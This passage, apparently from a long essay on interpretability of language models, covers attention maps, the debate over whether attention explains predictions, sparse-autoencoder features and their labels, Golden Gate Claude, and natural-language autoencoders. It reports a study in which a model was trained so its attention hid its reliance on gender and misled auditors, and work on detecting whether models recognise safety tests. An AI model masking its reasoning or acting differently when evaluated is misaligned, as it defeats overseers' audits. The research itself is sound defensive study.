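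Four of the 11 found the fault with the ages. One noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were three names for the same category. Three noticed that the table contained education twice, as a label and as a number. Such duplication matters for attribution because the model can split the importance between the two columns, making each look minor. But ten of the 11 realized that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, and eight could suggest improvements from a handful of misclassified cases.

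In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants across the research also leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it, and some saw a polished, publicly available tool as a reason for trust. To test this tendency, Kaur and colleagues showed people explanations deliberately altered to make no sense. People still leaned towards using the model, although the more experienced data scientists did so less strongly.

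## Attention maps: a designers' picture taken for an explanation

Attention maps, which colour the words of a text by attention weight, began as a way for designers to inspect a translation program. A Transformer computes these weights whenever it processes a text, so colouring the words takes almost no extra computation. The result looks just like the coloured restaurant review, and many researchers have since presented such pictures as explanations of a model's output.

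### From scores to weights

Earlier translation networks squeezed a whole source sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length and wrote the translation from that list. Quality dropped sharply as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list of numbers, hⱼ, for each source word j. Before writing word i of the translation, their model compares its current state, sᵢ₋₁, with each of these lists and computes a score for the match:

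eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

Here a is a small neural network. The model then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(eᵢₘ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three source words would give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally, the model mixes the lists in these proportions and uses the mixture to choose the next word:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model to improve the translations, without any labels showing which French word corresponds to which English word. On the standard BLEU measure, which compares a translation with a human one, the new model scored 26.8 and a comparable model without attention scored 17.8.

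To see what the model had learned, Bahdanau and colleagues drew the weights as a grid, with a column for each English word and a row for each French one. The squares run from black for a weight of 0 to white for 1. Most of the bright squares lie on the diagonal, because the two languages mostly keep the same word order. For "European Economic Area", they run in the opposite direction, because French puts "zone" first. For "the man", translated as "l'homme", the model gave weight to both English words when it produced "l'", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. Anyone who reads both languages can quickly check such a grid.

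Designers soon also used the grids to compare models. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) set the grids of several variants beside the correct word alignment. A variant that could draw on only a few source words at a time had a much sharper grid than one that could use the whole sentence. The grid for the unrestricted variant also showed that it tended to refer back to the beginning of the sentence.

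In a Transformer, attention connects positions within the same text. The model multiplies the list of numbers at each position by trained matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where qᵢ·kⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries and d is the number of entries in a key. The model then adds up the values in these proportions. One set of matrices forms an attention head, and every layer has several heads working side by side. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so a single sentence produces 384 grids.

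### Finding one's way through hundreds of heads

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, an open-source tool that displays these weights at three levels of detail. The head view lists the tokens of a text twice, side by side, and joins them with lines that get heavier as the weight rises. Using this view, Vig found a head in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which each word attends to the one before it. Other heads picked out list items, verbs or acronyms.

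The model view shows every attention head as a thumbnail in a table, with layers as rows and heads as columns. A designer working on paraphrase detection, where the model has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, would want to find the heads that connect words across the two sentences. She can spot them by their cross-hatched pattern.

The neuron view shows how the individual entries of the query and key produce an attention weight. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose attention decreases with distance, and saw that a few entries caused most of the decrease. Changing these entries might lengthen or shorten the span of text the head attends to. Vig suggests using a longer span for scientific texts than for children's stories, but did not try this.

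In a use case on gender bias, Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He", and had it write the rest. The continuation after "She" implied that the nurse was speaking, and the one after "He" implied the doctor. In the head view, Vig found a head that seems to link pronouns to the people they refer to. In that head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". A designer could start with this head, but to find out whether it causes the bias, she would have to change it and see whether GPT-2 continues the sentences differently. Vig's demonstration does not include this test. Vig also warns that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions.

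Like BertViz, most other tools display one text at a time. exBERT draws heat maps, and Dodrio arranges the heads in a grid for direct comparison. A designer who suspects that a head always attends to the previous word must therefore try one sentence after another. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, built a tool that shows many texts together. They first interviewed five machine learning researchers, four of them doctoral students, and drew three goals from the conversations. The researchers wanted to understand how attention shapes a model's behaviour, to compare heads (partly in order to remove redundant ones), and to find anomalies that might point to a fault. From these goals the team derived four tasks for the tool:

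- show all heads at once;
- explore how queries and keys interact;
- move between a single sentence, a head and the whole model;
- accept other models and datasets.

None of the goals is to tell a user why she received a particular answer.

AttentionViz plots the queries and keys of a head as points, so that a query should lie close to the keys it attends to. In the raw data the two groups often lie far apart, which makes them hard to compare. Yeh and colleagues move them together by adding the same vector to every key. For a given query, this raises every score by the same amount c, and the weights stay as they were:

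exp(eⱼ + c) / Σₘ exp(eₘ + c) = exp(eⱼ) / Σₘ exp(eₘ)

They can also multiply all queries by a number and divide all keys by the same number, since this doesn't change the query-key products. After these adjustments, distance is a good guide to attention in BERT (a correlation of −0.94 between distance and the query-key product) and a fair one in GPT-2 (−0.79).

Some tools come closer to offering attention as an explanation. *AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) displays the weight that each token gives to itself, on the grounds that it may indicate the token's importance. In the paper's example, a version of BERT sorts BBC news items by topic, and the tool colours the tokens and shows the probability of each topic above them. In an item classified as "business", the tokens "trillion" and "uk" have high weights, which suggests to the reader that these words led to the classification.

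### Why a weight is not a contribution

Suppose a model with a single attention head calls a review negative if its score exceeds 0.25. In the two-word review "dull film", the head gives "film" a weight of 0.8 and "dull" a weight of 0.2. How much each word adds to the score depends on both its weight and how much the information at its position changes the score per unit of weight.

| Word | Attention weight | Push per unit of weight | Contribution |
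|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "dull" | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The score is 0.48, so the model calls the review negative. An attention map would show "film" with four times the weight of "dull", although "dull" contributed five times as much to the score. If the designer removes "dull" and gives all the weight to "film", the score falls to 0.1 and the verdict changes. If she instead removes "film", the word the map emphasizes, the score rises to 2.0 and the model still calls the review negative.

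The example also assumes that each position holds information about its own word only. In a real network, earlier layers have already mixed information from different words, so the numbers at the position of "film" may carry much of the meaning of "dull". A large weight on that position is therefore weak evidence that the word "film" itself mattered.

### Is attention an explanation?

In 2019, researchers began to disagree about how much this matters in trained models. Most of their experiments used one layer of attention on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word.

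Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news, hospital discharge notes and question answering. To test the first, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings with a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for messages about hockey and baseball. Rankings based on leaving words out agreed about as poorly with attention but much better with the gradients. In a simpler network that does not mix the words before attention, the coefficient for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

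For the predictions, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text 100 times while leaving the rest of the model alone. The output often barely moved, even where one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the weights α′ that differed most from the original α without changing the prediction ŷ by more than a small amount:

maximize D(α′, α) subject to |ŷ(α′) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

D is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions and cannot exceed 0.69. The search got close to that limit for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was texts about patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few telling words determine the output in those cases.

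Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a gold standard, and that the model might never produce the substitute weights on its own. A text may also support several valid explanations. For example, a review can contain both "boring" and "awful", and either word is a good reason for a negative verdict, though "waste" and "was" are hardly two good reasons for the same one.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests the weaker claim that attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, whether or not they identify the right words of the original text. In classifiers that sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, Serrano and Smith set a weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they again added up to 1, and checked whether the model changed its answer. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random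 one. Yet in models that weigh whole sentences, neither removal changed the answer for 84% to 90% of the texts.

Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights one after another until the model's answer changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the largest weights first should change the answer quickly. They compared this order with a ranking by gradient and a ranking by gradient times weight, the calculation used in the "dull film" table. In every model that mixed information between words before applying attention, the number of texts where the gradient order changed the answer faster was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did. Without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradients or better. Both 2019 papers thus found that attention is most informative in simple models, which designers need the least help understanding.

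Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to Jain and Wallace's search for substitute weights because it chose the weights separately for every text and no trained model produced them. An average film review has 179 tokens, so it is unsurprising that someone free to set 179 weights can find another set that gives the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that a designer can run on her own model.

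Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether each task needs attention at all by giving every word the same weight. This hardly affected performance on the two news datasets, so they dropped both, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's substitute weights look less remarkable.

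They then trained an adversary, a complete model rewarded for matching the original's predictions while producing different weights. On all four remaining datasets, the adversaries classified about as well as the originals, but their weights usually could not differ from the originals' as much as those Jain and Wallace had found. For the last test, they took weights from one model and fixed them in a much simpler one that processes each word separately. If the weights carry real information about which words matter, they should help the simple model. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine the share of cases it finds with the share of its finds that are correct (1 is perfect).

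| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights mostly hurt its performance, except on the anaemia records, where they differed less from the original weights. Ordinary attention therefore contains some information about which words are useful.

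Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, but the adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone seeking the one faithful explanation. The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Attention weights contain information about the importance of inputs, but a reader cannot infer from the weights alone why the model reached its answer.

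*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows most clearly what this means for third parties. The researchers trained a model to read short biographies and predict whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They had reduced the number of female surgeons and male physicians in the data, so gender helped with the prediction. In the ordinary model, words such as "she" and "Mr." received about half of all attention. The researchers then trained a version that was also penalized for attending to those words. The words' share of attention fell below 0.1%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the new version was still using gender. In a related task, the team set the attention on gender words to zero, and the model still classified over 99% of the texts correctly because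 the information had already spread to neighbouring positions.

Three graduate students who did not know about the project then looked at highlighted biographies. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when shown the ordinary weights and none when shown the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4. An auditor who accepted the attention map as evidence would therefore have cleared a biased model. Three readers are very few, but they agreed almost perfectly, and the display gave them no way to notice the deception. The model actually used the manipulated weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to substitute weights does not apply.

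### An argument about goals and users

Bastings and Filippova thought the debate had skipped the prior question of what the explanation is for and who will use it. Their argument for preferring attribution scores to attention weights has four premises.

1. People who use attention as an explanation usually want to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction.
2. The intended user is typically a model developer.
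3. A developer needs faithfulness more than plausibility, because the model she wants to understand and improve may not work the way people expect.
4. Attribution methods serve this purpose better, since they usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output.

So a developer with this goal has no good reason to prefer attention. Convenience is not a reason either, because computing a gradient takes one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could use the gradients instead.

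The first premise fits the 2019 debate but not every attention display. Vig was looking for attention heads that a designer could study or alter, and scoring each input word would not have identified them. Bastings and Filippova allow for this, calling research into the role of attention perfectly justified.

The second premise is weaker. Pruthi and colleagues, whose work Bastings and Filippova discuss, explicitly question using attention to explain decisions to outsiders, and they worry about regulators. But attention maps are no better suited to a regulator than to a developer, because the regulator also needs a faithful explanation and is less able to check whether it is faithful.

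The fourth premise holds only as a comparison. Five attribution methods gave three different pairs of scores for "not bad", and Bastings and Filippova report that some methods are unreliable and endorse none. But an attribution score has the advantage of being defined in terms of the output, so a designer can say what it measures. An attention weight shows how a head mixed its inputs, but not what the rest of the model did with the mixture. Even in translation, where attention maps were first used, Bastings and Filippova cite a comparison in which attribution scores matched words between the two languages better than attention did.

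They grant that attention may suit a different user with a different goal. Their example is Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, which they say shows that supervised attention helps people accomplish a task faster. The experiment does not support that description. Strout and colleagues compared two classifiers of film reviews, each of which highlighted the three sentences to which it gave the most weight. One classifier's attention was supervised, meaning that it learned its weights from sentences people had marked as reasons for a verdict, while the other learned its weights without such help. Crowdworkers saw the verdict and two highlighted copies of the review, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the verdict. The crowdworkers preferred the supervised highlights for 43% of 166 reviews and the unsupervised ones for 20%, and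 called the two equal for 36%. The researchers reported no times, and the crowdworkers did not have to classify any reviews themselves.

The study therefore measured plausibility. A model trained on reasons that people had marked produced highlights that other people found convincing. Such highlights are useful to somebody who wants to skim a long review, but the study does not show that they helped anyone make a better decision. Strout and colleagues also noticed that, in the few reviews both models got wrong, the supervised model tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong verdict, while the unsupervised model more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. They call the sample too small for a conclusion. If the pattern is real, the highlights a customer finds more convincing would be less likely to alert her to a wrong verdict. Explanations of wrong predictions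 similarly misled readers of beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

### What designers find in the maps

Designers can still use attention maps to form hypotheses about the model's parts. With AttentionViz, Yeh and colleagues saw that some of BERT's heads formed spirals when plotted. When they coloured the points by position in the sentence, they found that each token in these heads attends to a close neighbour. A designer can recognize such heads in the overview without reading any sentences.

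Designers and customers could also read the same map differently because of how attention falls on the first token. In many GPT-2 heads, especially in later layers, most of the attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Yeh and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that a head attends to this token when the pattern it responds to is absent. They let users of AttentionViz hide the token to make weaker connections easier to see. Škrlj and colleagues also found the first token emphasized in most of their news items. They thought the cause might be a bias from BERT's original training, but also considered that the first word might matter to the topic. A customer who saw a brightly coloured "The" at the start of her text would have no way to tell which explanation was right, and no way to hide the token.

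AttentionViz also revealed a possible fault. In GPT-2 the keys were often much larger than the queries, whereas in BERT the two were similar in size. None of the experts the team consulted could explain the difference. A later paper on image models identified uncontrolled growth in query and key sizes as a cause of serious training instability, so the difference may deserve a closer look.

The experts had doubts about the displays too. AttentionViz has to flatten points from many dimensions into two or three, which distorts the distances between them, and one researcher asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The tool also leaves out the values, which carry the information a head passes on, because the team had not found a clear way to draw them next to the queries and keys. Two experts wanted to follow attention through the whole model, not just within single heads, as a step towards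 tracing cause and effect.

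## Feature dashboards and the short labels made from them

An attention map shows where a head draws information from, but not what the information is about. Designers look at the activations to find that out. The simplest approach is to run a large collection of texts through the model, pick out those that make one neuron most active, and look for what they share. These texts often have very little in common. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

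### More concepts than neurons

The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents each concept as a feature, a direction in its activations, and these directions overlap. Suppose a model with only two neurons represents citations as (1, 0), Korean text as (0, 1) and web requests as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is then active for citations and web requests, and the second for Korean text and web requests, so neither neuron has a single meaning, although each direction does. This works only if the three kinds of text rarely occur together, because a Korean text with citations could produce the same activations as a web request. A real model has many more neurons, so its directions can be almost at right angles and interfere much less.

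A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that designers train to pull the directions apart. Let x be the list of activations at one token. The autoencoder computes how active each feature is, then rebuilds x from the features:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Training chooses w, a, b and d to minimize the average, over many tokens, of

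‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by combining tiny activations with very long directions.

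In the two-neuron model, the autoencoder can rebuild (0.6, 0.8) perfectly from the web-request direction at strength 1, or from citations at 0.6 plus Korean at 0.8. With λ = 5, the loss is 5 for the first solution and 7 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

The formula used to score an autoencoder does not measure meaning. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an autoencoder would score just as well if nobody could make sense of its features. Designers therefore have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

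Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an autoencoder to split 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. In a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, automatic descriptions predicted the features' activations significantly better than the neurons'.

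The dictionary was far from complete. About 65% of the 34 million features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. So the model may represent a concept even when a search finds no feature for it, perhaps through several broader features at once.

### What a dashboard shows

Designers study a feature using a dashboard, a page whose panels each show a different kind of evidence about it. The open-source website Neuronpedia publishes dashboards for many models.

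| Panel | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Texts with the strongest activations, coloured by token | What activates the feature most? |
| Histogram of activations, with the share of tokens on which the feature is active | How often is it active, and how strongly? |
| Output words promoted and suppressed | Which next words does its direction favour or disfavour? |
| Test field | Is it active on a text the researcher makes up? |
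| Steering | What does the model write when someone turns the feature up or down? |

Templeton and colleagues worked through most of these questions for a feature that was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python code. In texts they made up to test it, the feature was inactive on misspelled English prose but active on similar bugs in other programming languages and on a division by zero. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code rather than spelling mistakes in general. Steering showed that the feature also affects what the model writes. The model produced an invented error message when the researchers turned the feature up on correct code, and when they turned it down on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

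The histogram helps prevent a different mistake, which is judging a feature only by the examples at the top of the list. Those are the most extreme cases, and features are often less specific at lower activations. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

The panel of output words can be hard to reconcile with the rest of the dashboard. Neuronpedia labels one feature of Google's Gemma 2 model "hello world greeting variations", yet the tokens it promotes most are "Then", a full stop and "Therefore". Both could be right, since the text that activates a feature need not resemble the text it makes likely. Neuronpedia labels a feature of Gemma 3 "code snippets", but its promoted tokens include a string of exclamation marks and brackets, a typesetting command and fragments of Thai,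 Korean and Japanese. The feature is active on 0.425% of tokens, and the page shows "No Scores" for the label. A designer can investigate further with the test field, but somebody who sees only the label has no reason to.

### From dashboard to label

With millions of features to label, designers leave most of the work to language models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure for neurons. GPT-4 was given texts with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what activates the neuron. A simulator, also a language model, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on text where they were not shown. The description was scored by how closely these predictions matched the real activations.

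Take the sentence "The bridge crosses the bay" and a feature with activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 and 6 on its five words. Suppose the label is "bridges". The simulator predicts 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are 2.8 and 1.6, and the correlation is

r = (8·8 − 5·2.8·1.6) / √[(8² + 6² − 5·2.8²)(8² − 5·1.6²)] = 41.6 / 55.8 ≈ 0.75.

That score looks respectable, even though the label misses one of the two words that activate the feature. In a longer text, the omission can barely lower the score. If 50 words include "bridge" ten times, always with an activation of 8, and "bay" once, with an activation of 6, the label "bridges" scores 0.97. A designer can look for the missing case among the examples, but a third party who receives only the label and its score cannot tell that anything is missing.

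Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those written by people. OpenAI adds that the labels describe only the input. A neuron active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences, and "full stops" would be a correct label in both cases.

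Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, check a label by writing new texts. Their method works for any "text module", meaning anything that turns a text into a number, such as a neuron or a model of how a brain region responds to language. It finds the three-word phrases with the highest responses and has GPT-3 propose five explanations. For each explanation, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that do not:

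score = average response to fitting sentences − average response to the others

The unit is the standard deviation of the module's responses to ordinary text. To test the method, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules whose correct explanations they knew. It recovered 88% of these explanations, but only 67% when the phrases came from a randomly chosen dataset that might contain little relevant text. Some of the wrong explanations were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for a module that detected derogatory text. Others were too vague to be useful, such as "language" for one that detected ungrammatical sentences.

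This score would not reveal the problem with the bridge label either. Sentences about bridges would produce high activations, neutral sentences would produce low ones, and nothing would prompt GPT-3 to write about a bay. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a stricter test, which checks whether a neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. By that standard, even the labels GPT-4 was most confident about in the work by Bills and colleagues had high error rates.

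Cost has been less of an obstacle than accuracy. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the texts

Labels are also limited by the texts the labelling model saw. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. They ran the same unmodified model on different sets of texts, and the top sentences from each set suggested a different but convincing pattern. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they showed people handling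 documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie.

The researchers then examined 25 random neurons and 33 random directions, using four collections of text. Two people looked at each list of ten sentences without knowing whether it held the top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions and 14% of the random selections. The result for random directions is the most troubling for anyone who relies on top examples, because nobody had reason to think those directions were meaningful. The average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

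Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so the sentences at the extreme of almost any direction tend to lie close together and share a theme. Each collection of sentences covers only a narrow part of the language, so a different collection has different sentences at the extremes. People's readiness to see patterns also contributes, and some annotators found almost three times as many patterns per list as others. The researchers don't dismiss the search for meaningful directions. In all four collections, some words became steadily more or less common along certain neurons, more often than chance would explain. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

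*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows that advice by using a mixed collection of texts, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The experiment with BERT shows that ten similar sentences are weak evidence for a label, but it predates sparse autoencoders for language models, so it does not show how many of their features have the same problem. Neuronpedia's dashboards show which texts they draw on, while a two-word label such as "code snippets" does not. The dashboard for that feature shows that it was active in chatbot conversations, so a designer could also try it on novels.

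### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public try the Golden Gate Bridge feature, one of Claude's internal features. Templeton and colleagues had already checked it. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 texts that activated the feature, and judged that all the texts that activated it most strongly fit the label. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in other languages. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

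For 24 hours, visitors to Anthropic's website could talk to a version of Claude with the feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge. In a post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison reports that its first suggested name for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate" and that its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included pouring the chocolate over the bridge.

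Anthropic wanted to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have", and it succeeded. Third parties usually have to take a designer's word that a feature does something. Here they could ask the model anything and see one internal change affect its answers on unrelated subjects, which is better evidence than a label or a list of examples.

But a visitor could not have told from the conversation how Anthropic had produced the effect, because an instruction to mention the bridge in every answer might have produced similar responses. Anthropic stated that it had used no such instruction and had not retrained the model. It described the intervention as a "precise, surgical change" to the activations. Anthropic warned users in the interface not to expect "reasonable" responses, so "precise" applied only to the change itself. Visitors also could not find out what the feature does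 at ordinary strength, or which features had shaped an answer they had received the week before.

The choice of example also made interpretation look easier than it is. Templeton and colleagues picked the bridge and a few other features because their meanings were straightforward, and warned that these features were not representative. Anthropic's announcement mentioned that the same techniques could adjust features related to deception and dangerous code, but left out the research paper's caution that a model can have a feature for lying because it knows about lies, even if it never tells one. A regulator would need that caution to interpret a feature labelled "deception".

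### Sentences in place of labels

By October 2026 Neuronpedia's visitors could search more than 50 million features and other directions, from models by Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others. They can search by running a text through a model or by comparing a query with the labels. A poor label can therefore keep a designer from finding a feature, as well as mislead them about it. The same language model wrote two labels for one feature of a small Gemma model, "science/tech" and "bleed", and Neuronpedia lists both.

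Newer methods turn activations directly into sentences, without a dictionary of features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A designer might ask which language the text is in, or whether the model has recognized that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that omits the question, because a question can suggest an answer to the oracle.

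Their system uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation list h and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild h. The researchers train both to reduce the average squared error and report the result as

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where ĥ is the rebuilt list and h̄ is the average of all the lists. A system that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went on rising. The score measures how well the reconstructor can use the text, and the reconstructor doesn't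 need it to be readable.

The resulting sentences resemble feature labels, but a label summarizes one direction across many texts, while the verbalizer describes everything it can about a single moment in a single text. Lin and Chanin (2026) combined the two methods in *Natural Language Autoencoders* by feeding feature directions into a verbalizer. This sometimes produced reasonable labels, though they say they have "no idea why this (sometimes) works".

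### Checking the sentences

Anyone who has the text the model was reading can check a verbalizer's claims about that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false, and that further training did not reduce the share. For example, the verbalizer was given a passage about Korean historical records and named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be right. The team therefore advises people to read a verbalizer's output for its themes.

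Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction cannot show whether they are true, because a sentence can identify an activation without explaining it. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half. Replacing the second half with a false account of the state's purpose would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and found that removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the trend was noisy and they tested only claims about the text.

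The researchers relied on other evidence for claims about the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". When an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian, the verbalizer's text suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. They have also compared the verbalizer's text with graphs that link features, and tried it in audits.

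*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked in another way, using models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The researchers put into words the difference between the trained models' activations and those of the original models, and this recovered the secret word for most of the trained models. But they knew what to look for, which someone investigating an ordinary model doesn't.

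A verbalizer can also succeed on such tests for other reasons. It may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and comment on that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. It may also draw on its own knowledge instead of the other model's, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate when both models come from the same base model. The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes one source of error easier to spot. It first reconstructs a text from the activation, and a separate model then answers questions about that text, so a designer can read what the answer is based on.

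Designers most want the method for the claims that are hardest to verify, such as whether a model has recognized a safety test without saying so. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, mentions of testing in the sentences stayed level or fell. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would produce the same result.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, gives a simpler account than the research paper. It says the method "does speak for itself", although it admits that the explanations can be wrong. It reports that, on 26% of the problems in a standard programming test, the explanations indicate that the model is aware of being evaluated. The research paper counts a transcript as aware if the explanation for any one of 50 sampled tokens suggests it. It calls that rule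 arbitrary and warns against reading the percentages as the model's actual degree of belief. A designer can use the percentages to compare two tests, but a lay reader would probably take the 26% at face value.

Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about a model's "true thoughts" will treat such a sentence as testimony, or assume that its absence clears the model. Its absence may not clear the model, because a concept can be present in the activations without the oracle reporting it (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

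## An addition problem: what the model computed and what it said it did

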